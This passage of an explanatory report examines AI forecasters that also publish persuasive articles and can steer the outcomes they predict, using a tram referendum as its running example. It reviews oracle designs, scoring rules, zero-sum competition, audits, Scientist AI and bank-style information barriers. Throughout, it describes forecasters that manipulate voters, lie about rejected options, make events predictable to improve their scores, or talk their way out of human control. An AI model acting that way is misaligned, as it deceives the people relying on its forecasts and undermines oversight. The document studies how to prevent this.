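This arrangement could create a feedback loop without anyone intending it. Suppose Grok overestimates the tram's chances at 70% and its analysis persuades traders to push the price from 60 cents to 68. If Grok then treats the new price as evidence, its mistake will look like independent confirmation. Many AI forecasters stay close to market prices, so the error could also spread to other companies' systems. The loop would be stronger in a small market, since most traders in a large one have other sources and would keep it weak.

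These ties make all four routes possible for xAI, but none of the reporting on them shows that the company has slanted Grok's answers or X's posts to suit a forecast or a bet. The companies did not fully disclose the terms of the deal between X and Polymarket, so it is unclear whether Musk's group earns more when people trade more. It is also unclear whether employees who can change Grok's answers are allowed to bet on the events it discusses. DeMarinis, by comparison, has prohibited Maryland's poll workers from placing election-related bets.

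## Can a forecaster be designed so that influence earns it nothing?

Ordinary accuracy scores reward influence because a forecaster can raise its score by making an event more predictable. Researchers have proposed several ways of paying or training a forecaster that remove this reward. Most assume that the system can affect the world only through its forecasts, so they need changes or stop working when the same system also publishes articles.

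### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

In AI safety research, an oracle is a system that can only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a "counterfactual oracle", which earns a score only when nobody reads its answer. A lottery decides what happens to each answer. Usually the system shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterwards. Occasionally the answer stays hidden, and an automatic process waits for the outcome and scores the system's accuracy. The reward is

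R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if it doesn't, F is the outcome, o is the answer and S is a proper scoring rule. An answer that people read may influence the outcome but earns nothing, and an answer that earns a score can't influence anyone. The system does best by giving its honest estimate for a world in which nobody sees the forecast.

Suppose the finance office hides 1% of the answers it receives about tram votes, and voters like to back a winner, as in the earlier bandwagon example. The measure has a 60% chance of passing if no forecast appears, and publishing 60% raises the chance to 62%. The oracle reports 60%, so its forecast is two points too low in the 99% of cases where voters read it.

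Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same kind of error when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the prediction stayed hidden, a company earned its normal profit. If people saw it, the company earned 70% of its normal profit plus 60% of the prediction, so a company with a normal profit of 6 and a prediction of 6 earned 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on public ones. Its public prediction for that company would have been correct only if it had predicted 10.5, which the design does not reward it for doing.

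Hiding so few answers also weakens the incentive to be accurate. At the office's rate of $1,000 per unit of Brier loss, a ten-point exaggeration normally costs a forecaster $10 on average. If only one answer in a hundred counts, it costs ten cents. The office can restore the incentive by paying a hundred times as much when the answer is hidden. On those occasions, it also has to draw up its budget without a forecast. It can't safely ask a second oracle instead, because the first might anticipate this and would then be forecasting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. The design is also limited to questions that an automatic process can check. To check whether a medical treatment works, someone has to try it, even when the answer stays hidden.

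The system's articles can still influence the outcome when its forecast is hidden. If they raise the measure's chance of passing from 60% to 80%, the expected loss on the scored occasions falls from 0.24 to 0.16. Multiplying the reward by a hundred on those occasions would restore the incentive to influence the outcome along with the incentive to be accurate.

The operator therefore has to withhold the articles whenever it hides the forecast. A newspaper covering a hundred cities would have to drop its tram coverage in about one of them, chosen at random, until after the vote. Anything the system published before the lottery could still affect its score. Because the score would depend only on votes held without its articles, the system would forecast 60% everywhere, while the true chance in the other 99 cities was 80%. The finance office would be budgeting with an honest forecast that was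 20 points too low.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a "low-bandwidth oracle", which must choose its answer from a short list that people have judged safe, such as "yes" and "no". The aim is to stop a very capable system from talking its way out of human control. Because people always read the answer, the oracle can still gain from a self-fulfilling one, and they warn against questions where naming an unlikely outcome could make it likely. An article offers far more room for manipulation than a one-word answer. An operator could limit the system to twenty approved drafts, but the system could still influence a vote by choosing the most effective one.

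### Forecasting the result of each possible response

Instead of hiding a forecast, a principal can ask for a conditional forecast, which gives one probability for each possible response. Suppose the tram measure has passed and the city has to choose between contractors A and B. The forecaster estimates the chance that the line will open on time with each one. If the forecast can affect the opening date only through the city's choice, it has no further effect once the city has chosen. Boeken and colleagues call this forecast-invariance. They proved that when researchers know only which things can cause which, this condition is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that a correct forecast exists. If the forecast can affect the outcome in any other way, there are possible cases in which every forecast would be wrong.

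Publishing the forecast can affect when the work finishes, even after the city has hired B. A bank that reads that B has a 25% chance of finishing on time may charge B more for a loan, which could delay the work. Articles can too, since an unflattering one might persuade B's engineers to look for other jobs. The forecaster could give a probability for every combination of contractor and article, which would make a correct forecast possible again. But the system that writes the articles could then choose the one that made the opening date easiest to predict.

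Even without articles, a forecaster can gain by lying about an option that the city then rejects, a problem Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm described in 2010. Suppose that the true chances of finishing on time are 50% with A and 25% with B, and that the city hires whichever contractor has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster gets A hired and has an expected Brier loss of 0.25. If it instead reports 20% for A and the true 25% for B, the city hires B. The expected loss falls to 0.1875, and nobody discovers the lie because A never builds the line.

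The forecast for the chosen option can be false too. The city might prefer B because it is cheaper, but hire it only if the forecast gives it at least a 30% chance of finishing on time. If the forecaster honestly reports 25%, the city hires A and the forecaster's expected loss is 0.25. Reporting 30% gets B hired and lowers the expected loss to 0.19. Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary proper scoring rules can't prevent this under every decision rule a principal might use, even when the forecast affects the outcome only through the principal's choice.

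The first of two proposed repairs is to reward the forecaster mainly for how well the principal's decision turns out, with a small bonus for accuracy. If the city values an on-time opening at 1 and a late one at 0, hiring A is worth 0.5 on average and hiring B is worth 0.25. The accuracy bonus must be smaller than this gap of 0.25. With a bonus of 0.2 × (1 − Brier loss), the forecaster's expected reward is 0.65 if it is honest and about 0.41 if it lies to get B hired. This works only if the city knows what it wants, hires whichever contractor is forecast to do better, and knows roughly how far apart its options are. The forecaster is also rewarded when the line opens on time, so if it can publish articles, it has an incentive to write ones that help the project. That may be acceptable if the city has already decided to build a tram line, but not in a referendum where the city is supposed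 to be neutral.

The second repair removes the reward for predictability directly. The principal uses several outcomes to estimate the part of the Brier loss that comes from the event's uncertainty, and subtracts it. If f is the forecast and a fraction m of n comparable events happened, the score is

(m − f)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

Suppose ten similar cities hire the same contractor after a forecast of 60%, and seven of the lines open on time. The score is 0.01 − 0.023, or about −0.013. A single sample can give a negative score, but the average score equals the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance. The best possible average is therefore zero, however predictable the event is.

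This second repair handles a system that also publishes articles better than most designs do. If articles raise the chance of success from 60% to 80% and the forecast rises to match, the expected score is zero either way, so the forecaster gains nothing by writing them. But a forecaster that has already published 60% and then learns that the true chance is 50% can still gain by writing articles that raise the chance to 60%. It can also gain from articles that make an uncertain chance easier to estimate. The principal also needs at least two comparable outcomes for each action, but a city usually votes on a tram line only once.

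### Giving every option a chance

Lies about rejected options pay because nobody tests them, so a principal can discourage such lies by sometimes choosing an option that looks worse. In the method proposed by Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, the principal holds a lottery in which every action has some chance, then divides the score by the probability of the action it drew. Suppose that the city hires A with 95% probability and B with 5%. It divides a loss on A by 0.95 and a loss on B by 0.05. The expected total is

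0.95 × (loss on A ÷ 0.95) + 0.05 × (loss on B ÷ 0.05) = loss on A + loss on B.

The probabilities cancel out, so a forecaster gains nothing by changing which contractor the city is likely to hire. Honest forecasts have an expected total loss of 0.4375. Reporting 20% for A instead of 50% now adds 0.09 to that loss, even if the lower forecast makes the city much less likely to hire A.

Chen and colleagues proved that a forecaster does strictly best by being honest only if the principal has some chance of taking each action. The city must therefore follow the lottery's result, even though it will sometimes have to hire the contractor it thinks is worse. Making this less likely raises the largest possible payment. At $1,000 per unit of Brier loss, the greatest loss on B is $20,000 if B has a 5% chance of being chosen and $100,000 if it has a 1% chance. Few governments would use such a lottery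 to decide who builds a tram line, and fewer would use one to decide how to respond to an epidemic.

The lottery stops the forecaster from gaining by changing the city's choice, but the forecaster can still gain by making the result of a choice more predictable. For example, articles that raised A's chance of finishing on time from 50% to 80% would reduce the total loss. The operator could instead hold a lottery over whether to publish an article, and ask for a forecast of the result with the article and another without it. This would remove the reward for choosing to publish, but the system would still gain by writing an article that, if published, made the result easier to predict.

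### Making forecasters compete

Hudson proposes a method that uses several forecasters and needs no lottery. Each forecaster is scored on its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. With two forecasters, each one's score is the other's Brier loss minus its own. If an event becomes more predictable, both losses fall by the same amount and neither score changes, so a forecaster gains nothing by steering events toward predictable outcomes.

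The principal also needs a suitable rule for combining the forecasts. One of Hudson's rules uses the most favourable forecast for each option. If one forecaster falsely reports 20% for contractor A but its rival honestly reports 50%, the city still uses 50%, so the lie has no effect. If one forecaster exaggerates B's chance to 60%, the city hires B, and a rival that honestly reported 25% gains 0.35², or about 0.12, from the liar.

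Hudson proved that whenever no forecaster could gain by changing its report, the principal takes the best action and every report about that action is honest. Forecasts for rejected options may still be wrong, but nobody gains from the errors. If the principal is willing to choose at random among options it finds acceptable, it can also get honest forecasts for each of those. Unlike the method of Chen and colleagues, this doesn't require the principal to risk choosing a terrible option. Another theorem shows that any scoring method that treats all outcomes alike and all forecasters alike must have this zero-sum form to guarantee the best action and honest reports about it, so developers are unlikely to arrive at such a method by accident.

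In the toy experiments described earlier, zero-sum scoring kept the network from learning to manipulate. Its forecasts became more accurate across all eight actions, and the decision-maker's results kept improving. Hudson then tried to retrain networks that had already learned to manipulate. The most effective method, scoring two slightly different predictions from one network against each other, reduced manipulation faster and further than simply removing the credit for influence. The experiments used very small networks in an artificial world with eight possible outcomes, and no experiment of this kind seems to have used a language model or real events.

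The proofs assume that all the forecasters have the same information. A rival that has no information and always reports the same probability can't correct a dishonest forecast, and subtracting its score doesn't cancel the gain from a more predictable event. Two copies of one model would have the same information, which makes them suitable competitors.

A reader of Hudson's work raised a more serious objection, which applies to systems that can act as well as predict. Suppose everyone expects Bob to win an election. A forecaster could bribe Bob to withdraw, predict that Alice will win, and beat all its rivals. Hudson agreed, but replied that by default a predictive model can only make predictions.

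That reply doesn't protect a system that writes articles. Suppose two forecasters would both give the tram measure a 60% chance. One of them secretly prepares articles that will raise the chance to 80%, and forecasts 80%. Its rival reports 60%, so the writer gains 0.2², or 0.04. It would gain just as much from articles that lowered the chance to 40%, a change that would earn nothing under an ordinary accuracy score. Competition therefore removes the reward for making events predictable but creates a reward for surprising the other forecasters. The operator can limit this by showing all the forecasters the articles before they report. The writer then has an advantage only if it understands the articles' effect better than its rivals do.

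### Flat fees and audits

A simpler idea is to penalize dishonest forecasts. Chan adds an audit to an ordinary accuracy score, assuming that a larger misreport is more likely to fail it. A bank, for example, might have to hand over documents showing what its analysts believed. Even so, a forecaster does best by misreporting slightly unless the honest forecast is 0%, 50% or 100%, because a small enough exaggeration almost never fails the audit but still gains the forecaster something by influencing the event.

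The penalty does reduce the exaggeration. If p is the chance of the event before anyone sees the forecast, and the true chance moves by a fraction α of the gap between p and the forecast, the best report under the Brier loss is

p + α(2p − 1)/(qc + 2 − 4α),

where c is the fine, q determines how likely the audit is to catch a misreport, and the fine is large enough for a single best report to exist. When p is 60% and α is 0.2, the best report without an audit is about 63.3%, as in the earlier example of a weak reaction. Suppose that the probability of failing the audit equals the square of the exaggeration (q = 2) and that the fine is five units of Brier loss, or $5,000 at the finance office's rate. The best report is then about 60.4%.

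Chan shows that the exaggeration disappears if the principal stops paying for accuracy. The forecaster receives a flat fee and faces only the risk of failing an audit, so it does best by reporting honestly. It also no longer earns more by publishing articles that make the vote more predictable. But it has little reason to work hard on its estimate, and the auditor has to recognise a dishonest probability without knowing the true one. If the forecasts took the articles' effect into account, an audit of the forecasts would miss that influence, so the auditor would also have to examine the articles.

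Chan doubts that the approach would work on an algorithm, since it isn't clear how anyone could fine one. A principal could instead fine the company that operates it. That might deter the company from ordering slanted forecasts, but it wouldn't change what the model had learned in training unless the company retrained it.

### Removing the reward for changing people's minds

A developer can also try to remove the reward for influencing voters while leaving the system's other rewards in place. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose this for what they call delicate parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, where a good result is hard to define and deliberate harm is easy to do. The developer draws a causal influence diagram, then calculates the score as if the system's action had not affected the delicate part.

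The simplest test was a game in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push that person into a river. An agent trained in the ordinary way pushes the person and takes the short path. The new method scores every choice as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it still responds to events it didn't cause.

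For the referendum, the developer would estimate how people would have voted if a neutral article had appeared, and use that estimate to score the system's article. If the real article raised the chance of passing from 60% to 80%, the developer would still use 60%, so the change wouldn't improve the article's score. The developer shouldn't score the forecast this way, because a correct forecast of 80% would receive an extra penalty of 0.04. It could score the forecast against the real result instead. If one model produced both the forecast and the article, the developer would also have to make sure that the forecast's score didn't reinforce the article's wording.

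This is one of the few designs that deals with published content directly, but it depends on knowing what would have happened without that content. Farquhar and colleagues explain that when effects build up over several steps, experiments generally can't show this, so the developer needs a simulation or a reasonable guess. For a vote, that means a good model of the electorate, which an operator could also use to choose persuasive articles.

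A second limit is that a system can change people's minds without any incentive to. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in the simulated recommendation service that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had used. They removed the system's incentive to change users' tastes but let it try to earn their loyalty. Across 100 runs, the method reduced the change in tastes with little loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. Tastes still drifted because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their tastes somewhat. Krueger's remedy of moving programs between environments seemed to work at first but eventually led to more drift.

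The method is therefore safe only if accidental influence is mostly harmless. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that this may be true of political beliefs, since people already encounter influences from many directions. The persuasion experiments don't settle this, because their models were instructed to persuade. But if readers most enjoy tram articles that happen to favour the Yes side, a writer rewarded only for readership would regularly shift the vote, even though the shift earned it nothing.

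### A predictor with no goals

The designs described so far assume that a forecaster will pursue whatever its score rewards. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build one that doesn't pursue anything. He founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop such a system, called Scientist AI (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*). In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act, which a system can have in varying degrees. They aim to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

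The design centres on a model called the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true. Bengio and colleagues want to train it to approximate the answer a perfect reasoner would reach from the same starting assumptions and evidence. Two features of the training are meant to keep it from acquiring goals. The first, contextualisation, separates facts from claims about facts, so that "the tram will cost £200 million" is a different kind of statement from "the Yes campaign wrote that the tram will cost £200 million". The Predictor can then learn that campaigns make such claims without learning to make them itself. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* supports this by citing an Anthropic finding that models trained on text about undesirable behaviour become more likely to behave that way.

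The second feature, consequence-invariance, means that the effects of the Predictor's answers never feed back into its training. If a forecast of 70% helped to pass the tram measure, training would not reward the Predictor for causing that result. Bengio and colleagues distinguish predicting an answer's effects from choosing the answer for its effects, so the Predictor may take into account that voters will read its forecast. This allowance responds to critics of an earlier version, who argued that a system that ignored the effect of its own words would be less accurate. Honesty alone still can't determine the forecast when several would be correct, as in the earlier example of the bank run.

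In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that predictors with goals make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors, so training is unlikely to produce one by accident. This is reassuring only if training does not tend to favour them. If an operator trained many Predictors and kept whichever did best on live questions, the consequences of their answers could affect which one was kept, even if the training of each one had excluded those consequences.

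The work so far is mostly theoretical. In a 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue formally that the Predictor would not develop goals of its own. LawZero says the argument rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee, and the paper proposes experiments to test those assumptions. In November 2026, Be Giant reported that the system was still being built. No published test seems to show whether such a Predictor would forecast a live event without trying to influence it.

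The formal argument also doesn't cover larger systems built around the Predictor, such as one that publishes articles. An operator could steer the vote by using the Predictor to choose the most persuasive of twenty drafts, even if every forecast were honest and the Predictor had no goal. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in 2026, reports that Bengio now believes the Predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. A guarantee against hidden goals would still not stop an operator from openly giving the agent a goal.

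The Predictor might be more useful as a check on a separate writing model. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a similar role, in which an AI agent proposes a software patch and the Predictor estimates its consequences before independent checks and other controls are applied. A newspaper could likewise ask the Predictor how likely an article is to mislead readers, and refuse to publish it if the probability is above some threshold. This would protect readers only if the newspaper wanted to know the answer and acted on it.

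### How publishing affects each design

| Design | Main assumption | Effect of also publishing articles |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | Nobody sees the scored answers or tampers with the scoring | Influence pays again unless the operator withholds the articles too, and the forecast then describes a world without them |
| Low-bandwidth oracle | Every answer on the list is harmless | Articles give the system far more room to manipulate |
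| Conditional forecasts, paid by results | The forecast acts only through the principal's choice, and the principal knows what it wants | The forecaster gains from articles that help the principal's preferred outcome |
| Score with uncertainty removed | There are several comparable outcomes | Making the event predictable earns nothing in itself, but moving it towards a mistaken forecast does |
| Lottery over actions | Every action has a real chance | Articles can still make each action's result more predictable |
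| Zero-sum competition | Forecasters share the same information and can only forecast | Articles that surprise the other forecasters pay |
| Flat fee and audit | The auditor can recognise a dishonest forecast | Articles earn no accuracy reward, but an audit of forecasts alone misses them |
| Path-specific objective | The developer can estimate what would have happened otherwise | Changing minds earns nothing, but the articles may still do it by accident |
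| Scientist AI | Training produces a predictor without goals | The operator can use honest forecasts to choose the most persuasive article |

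## Does separating the forecasting and persuading roles work?

Most scoring designs work less well when the forecaster also publishes articles. An alternative is to stop one system or company from doing both jobs. Investment banks have tried to separate similar roles for more than twenty years. Their analysts forecast how companies will perform and advise investors whether to buy the shares, while their bankers earn fees for selling the same companies' shares to the public. A bank can therefore profit from a favourable forecast, much as an AI system's operator can when its client is a campaign.

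Michaely and Womack, in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999), studied 391 companies that first sold shares to the public in 1990 and 1991. US rules kept the banks that handled a sale from commenting on the company's value for 25 days afterward. In the month after that, analysts at the bank that led the sale issued 50% more "buy" recommendations than analysts at other banks. The shares that the lead bank's analysts recommended had on average been falling for the 30 days before the recommendation, while the shares that other analysts recommended had been rising.

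Michaely and Womack found that on the day of a "buy" recommendation, the share price rose by 2.7% if the analyst worked for the bank that led the sale of the company's shares and by 4.4% otherwise, after an adjustment for company size. Over the two years from the first sale, the shares recommended by the lead banks' analysts also returned over 50 percentage points less than those recommended by other analysts, although part of this gap had opened before the recommendations. If the lead banks' analysts had been optimistic because they knew the companies well, investors should have reacted more strongly to their recommendations, and the shares should have done better afterwards. Investors seem to have discounted the biased advice, but not by enough.

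At 12 of 14 banks, the shares of recommended companies that weren't clients did better than those of recommended clients, so differences in skill between banks don't explain the gap. It is harder to rule out that a company may choose a bank whose analysts already admire it, in which case the optimism came before the fee. But the analysts also had a clear motive, because those who helped win deals could earn bonuses two to four times as large as the bonuses of those who didn't.

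### The wall between analysts and bankers

In 2003, ten firms settled with US regulators over biased research, and two more followed in 2004 (WilmerHale, 2015). The twelve paid more than $1.4 billion, according to IR Impact's *Analyst settlements and bad banking behavior* (2014). The Global Research Analyst Settlement separated the firms' research from their banking and required a chaperone for communications between the two.

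The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, agreed to end the settlement's remaining terms in December 2025. SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) gives as one reason that an industry-wide rule now covers the same conflicts. That rule comes from FINRA, the body through which the US brokerage industry regulates itself, and its text is FINRA's *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports*. It requires information barriers, which are rules or technical measures that stop one part of an organisation from directing, paying or informing another. Among its main provisions:

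- Bankers may not review a research report before publication, and the company it covers may check only the facts.
- Bankers may not supervise analysts, influence their pay or set the research budget.
- A committee without bankers must approve each lead analyst's pay every year. It must consider how the recommended shares performed, and record its reasons.
- Analysts may not help to pitch for banking business or market a share sale for a client.
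- Analysts may not trade against their own published recommendations.

An AI model's operator decides what the model is rewarded for in training, which version to keep and how much computing power to give it. If the team that writes for the Yes campaign can choose between versions of the forecaster, that team has control similar to what bankers once had over analysts' bonuses.

Even for people, the rule doesn't fully remove the conflict of interest. It bans paying analysts for particular deals or for contributions to banking business, but their pay can still depend partly on the bank's total banking revenue if the analyst's report discloses this.

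### What changed at the banks

Separation seems to have reduced the bias, at least where regulators also imposed penalties. *Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias* (Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller, 2017) found that the bias fell substantially at the banks in the settlement. It also found strong evidence of bias both before and after the settlement at other banks, which had to follow industry rules on research too. The settling banks faced fines, bad publicity and stricter barriers at the same time, so the comparison can't show which of these reduced the bias.

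Other evidence supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. *Was the Global Settlement Effective in Mitigating Systematic Bias* (2015) examines analysts whose banks advised on mergers. Over the 180 days around a merger announcement, their optimism fell more in the United States than in other countries, but results for the 90 days beforehand were mixed. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reviewed the research and concluded that the settlement and related rules were associated with better recommendations. However, Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* describes a study in which recommendations improved for large investors but not for private individuals.

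Investors may also have lost information. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that optimistic ratings became rarer and more informative, while neutral and pessimistic ones became more common. Many firms also replaced a five-step rating scale with a less precise three-step one. *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures And Their Impact* cites evidence that unusually many top-ranked analysts left the profession after their pay changed.

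The settlement's effect on coverage is disputed. In a statement published by Mondo Visione, SEC Commissioner Mark Uyeda blamed the settlement for discouraging research on smaller companies. FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, agrees that coverage has shrunk but attributes this to several factors. Cook supported ending the settlement, and in *Time to Move On* he points out that analysts at several of the settling banks still broke the rules by soliciting business for a 2014 share sale. FINRA punished them under its own rules. The case supports Cook's view that FINRA's rules could replace the settlement, but it also shows that even a barrier with chaperones needs enforcement.

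### Five levels of separation for AI

An operator can separate forecasting from persuasion to different degrees. The table shows how each level of separation affects the four ways one role can corrupt the other. Each row assumes the operator has also taken the steps in the rows above it.

| What is separate | What it closes or narrows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Campaign work biasing the forecast, when the bias comes from an instruction to argue for one side | The same bias through shared memory or training; articles changing the vote; articles misleading traders or judges; the forecast as campaign material |
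| Memory and data access | Most of the remaining bias from campaign files and earlier conversations; articles timed around an unpublished forecast | Bias from training, and the other three routes once the forecast is public |
| Training | Bias that a model acquires by learning to persuade | The other three routes, because one operator still directs both models |
| Suppliers | Bias towards one developer's interests that both models might share | The other three routes, and errors common to most models |
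| Operators | All four routes as a way for one company to profit from both jobs | Bets and side payments; campaigns that quote a favourable forecast; articles that mislead the forecaster |

The first four levels mainly protect the forecast from the campaign work. They protect much less against the other routes, which depend on what the operator does with the results.

When separate operators run the forecasting and persuading systems, the two no longer share an owner. But a campaign can still look for the independent forecaster whose numbers suit it best, just as a company can choose a bank whose analysts already view it favorably. A published forecast can also still influence the vote.

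### Hiding the purpose from the forecaster

Separate prompts and memory are worth having only if telling a model what its answer is for changes the answer. *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth* (Cao, Jiang and Xu, 2026) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The model read transcripts of calls in which companies in the S&P 500 share index discuss their results with investors, and rated each company's business sentiment from −1 to 1. It rated each transcript once with a "goal-blind" prompt that gave no purpose, and once with a "goal-aware" prompt that added a sentence explaining that the rating would later help to predict the company's share return that month. The extra sentence should have made no difference, because the transcript was the same.

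The researchers then calculated the monthly return from buying the fifth of companies with the highest ratings and selling the fifth with the lowest. The model had no training data from after 1 October 2023, its knowledge cutoff. Before the cutoff, this strategy returned 1.55% a month with the goal-aware ratings and 1.07% with the goal-blind ones, a statistically significant difference. After the cutoff, it returned 2.27% and 2.24%, practically the same. In another test, goal-aware ratings gave more accurate forecasts of returns before the cutoff and less accurate ones after it.

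The likely explanation is that the model had learned in training what later happened to many of the companies, and this influenced its ratings when the prompt said they would be used for prediction. Cao and colleagues saw this happen in GPT-5's written reasoning when it rated First Republic Bank for April 2023, shortly before regulators seized the bank on 1 May. GPT-5 judged the transcript cautiously optimistic and gave 0.3 with the goal-blind prompt, but mentioned the coming failure and gave −0.55 with the goal-aware prompt.

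Removing the sentence that states the purpose may not be enough. When the researchers preceded the goal-blind prompt with an exchange about whether sentiment ratings predict share returns, the effect was about as large as when they stated the purpose. Telling the model to check its own rating for hindsight reduced the effect by about 45%. Google's Gemini 2.5 gave similar results in the main test.

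For the referendum, this suggests keeping the campaign's aims out of everything the forecaster can read, including saved conversations and file names. Telling it to ignore those aims would be a poor substitute. But the experiment did not test persuasion, since its stated purpose was to predict returns and nobody asked the model to favour one side. Much of the distortion also seems to have come from outcomes in the model's training data, which can't include the result of a vote that hasn't happened.

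In the earlier giraffe experiment, models shifted their estimates towards a good cause. This is closer to the campaign problem, although those models weren't writing for anyone either. Hiding the aims is a precaution that takes little effort, but nobody has measured its benefit in this setting.

*Form Meets Function*, from the securities industry's trade association SIFMA, makes a similar argument about human analysts. It contends that disclosing conflicts that analysts don't know about does little to protect investors. Not knowing about a conflict may well keep it from biasing an analyst's judgment, but the client is still exposed to a manager who knows about it and chooses which of several forecasts to publish.

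### Different suppliers, similar errors

Buying the forecaster and the writer from different suppliers, or asking several suppliers for a forecast, helps less if their models make the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, and leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made little difference. Spiro estimates that three such models are worth only about 1.3 independent forecasters, while the standard formula gives about 1.2.

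The correlation overstates how much the models have in common. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models face the same outcome. When an event happens, every forecast below 100% is too low, and when it doesn't, every forecast above 0% is too high. Suppose that three people write down random probabilities that average 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, for events that happen half the time. Their forecasts are completely independent, yet their errors have a correlation of

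0.5² ÷ (0.5² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.86.

A figure of 0.77 is therefore no proof that the models share a bias.

Another of Spiro's results is better evidence. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by an average of 7 points for Claude, 12 for GPT-4o and 14 for Gemini. Their bias also varied by topic much as human forecasters' bias did before ChatGPT existed (a correlation of 0.87, though across only five topics). If models learn these biases from human writing, switching suppliers won't remove them. The models tested are now old and couldn't search the news, so the bias may be larger or smaller today.

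Two models can both overrate the tram's chances without anyone gaining from it, so a shared error is not a conflict of interest. But because models from different suppliers can share errors, the finance office should give agreement between three suppliers much less weight than agreement between three independent opinions.

### What gets past a barrier

Hiding a forecast from the writers helps only until it is published, since they can then see which result would improve its score.

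A common owner is a bigger problem because it can give two teams the same interest even if they never communicate. Suppose the Yes campaign will pay the operator $100,000 if the measure passes, and the forecasting team receives 5% of the company's profits. If the whole fee is profit, the team gains $5,000 from a Yes vote. At the finance office's rate of $1,000 per unit of Brier loss, the team's accuracy payment for the referendum can't vary by more than $1,000, so the forecasters have a strong reason to want the measure to pass.

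Blocking only information between the forecasting and persuading models would leave a conflict of interest if the models shared profits or were chosen as a pair for the revenue they bring in. An information barrier doesn't remove shared incentives, which is why FINRA's rule also covers pay, budgets and supervision.

### The case for keeping the roles together

Separating the roles can make public messages less accurate, because an honest message often depends on a forecast. A health department that warns parents about measles needs to know how likely an outbreak is. Someone writing a leaflet about a proposed tram line has to estimate what it will cost and when it will open, and without a forecaster to consult, may repeat the campaign's figures or invent some. Banks also had a legitimate reason to involve analysts in share sales, because they would otherwise have had to employ two sets of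 experts on the same company.

*Conflict or Credibility* goes further and argues that conflicted research benefited investors. In its account, US law made it risky for companies to publish good news about themselves when selling shares, and a favourable report from the bank's analyst was a credible way to convey that news. This could be true of some reports, but the recommended shares in Michaely and Womack's study performed poorly, which is hard to reconcile with a benefit to investors.

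The stronger argument for integration applies only to information passing from forecasters to writers. Writers can use a finished forecast without instructing the forecasters or telling them who the clients are. The danger comes mainly from information or instructions passing from writers to forecasters, and from letting writers ask the forecaster which of twenty drafts would win the most votes.

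### An arrangement for the referendum

The city's simplest option is to buy its forecast from an operator that does no campaign work on the tram and has no bets on the result. If the only suitable operator also writes for the Yes campaign, the contract could set the following terms.

| | Forecasting side | Writing side |
|---|---|---|
| May see | Polls, public records and published articles from both campaigns, labelled by source | Forecasts that are already public |
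| May not see | The client list, fees, drafts and publication plans | Unpublished forecasts, or the forecasting model itself |
| Paid for | A flat fee for the referendum forecast | The articles, with no bonus for the result or the forecast's accuracy |
| Model chosen by | Staff with no campaign role, using past questions | Staff with no forecasting role |

Because the fee is flat, the operator earns nothing extra by making the vote more predictable. The city can check the forecaster's competence by looking at its record on questions in which the company has no client. Neither the forecasting staff nor the persuading staff may bet on the referendum, share in the other side's profits or receive part of a success fee. The company should also give up any success fee, since its managers would otherwise still have a stake in the vote.

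A forecaster that can't see the campaign's plans usually loses only a little useful information. In the earlier example, 4,000 chatbot conversations raised the measure's chance of passing from 60% to 64%. A forecaster without information about them would still report 60%, which adds 0.04² = 0.0016 to its expected Brier loss. If the campaign could raise the chance to 80%, the extra loss would be 0.04, and the city would have a better reason to ask both campaigns to disclose their plans to an independent forecaster.

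The finance office can receive the forecast privately and publish it after the vote, so voters can't react to it. If the law requires earlier publication, the office should release it to everyone at once, so the writing side and its client don't see it first.

An independent auditor should hold a log that neither the forecasting side nor the writing side can edit. It should record every forecast the model produced, with the time, the model version and all the input the model received. Otherwise the operator could run the model twenty times, get answers from 52% to 68% and publish the highest. Agreeing in advance to publish the median would remove that choice. The log should also record when each article was published, who ordered it, and any attempt by the writing side to use the forecasting model.

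The auditor can also use Cao and colleagues' design, asking the forecaster for the tram's chances many times and naming the Yes campaign as a client in half of the prompts and the No campaign in the other half. If the average answers differed by more than chance could explain, the forecaster would be sensitive to the client's identity, and any leak through the barrier could distort the forecast. The test would miss a bias common to both sets of answers.

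The contract also needs a penalty, because bias persisted at banks that had rules but were not part of the settlement. If the log showed a breach, the city could withhold the fee and exclude the operator from future work. These penalties may not deter an operator whose campaign work is worth far more than the city's business. In that case, the city would be safer with a less accurate forecaster that has no campaign clients.

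## Do disclosure and current law protect the audience?

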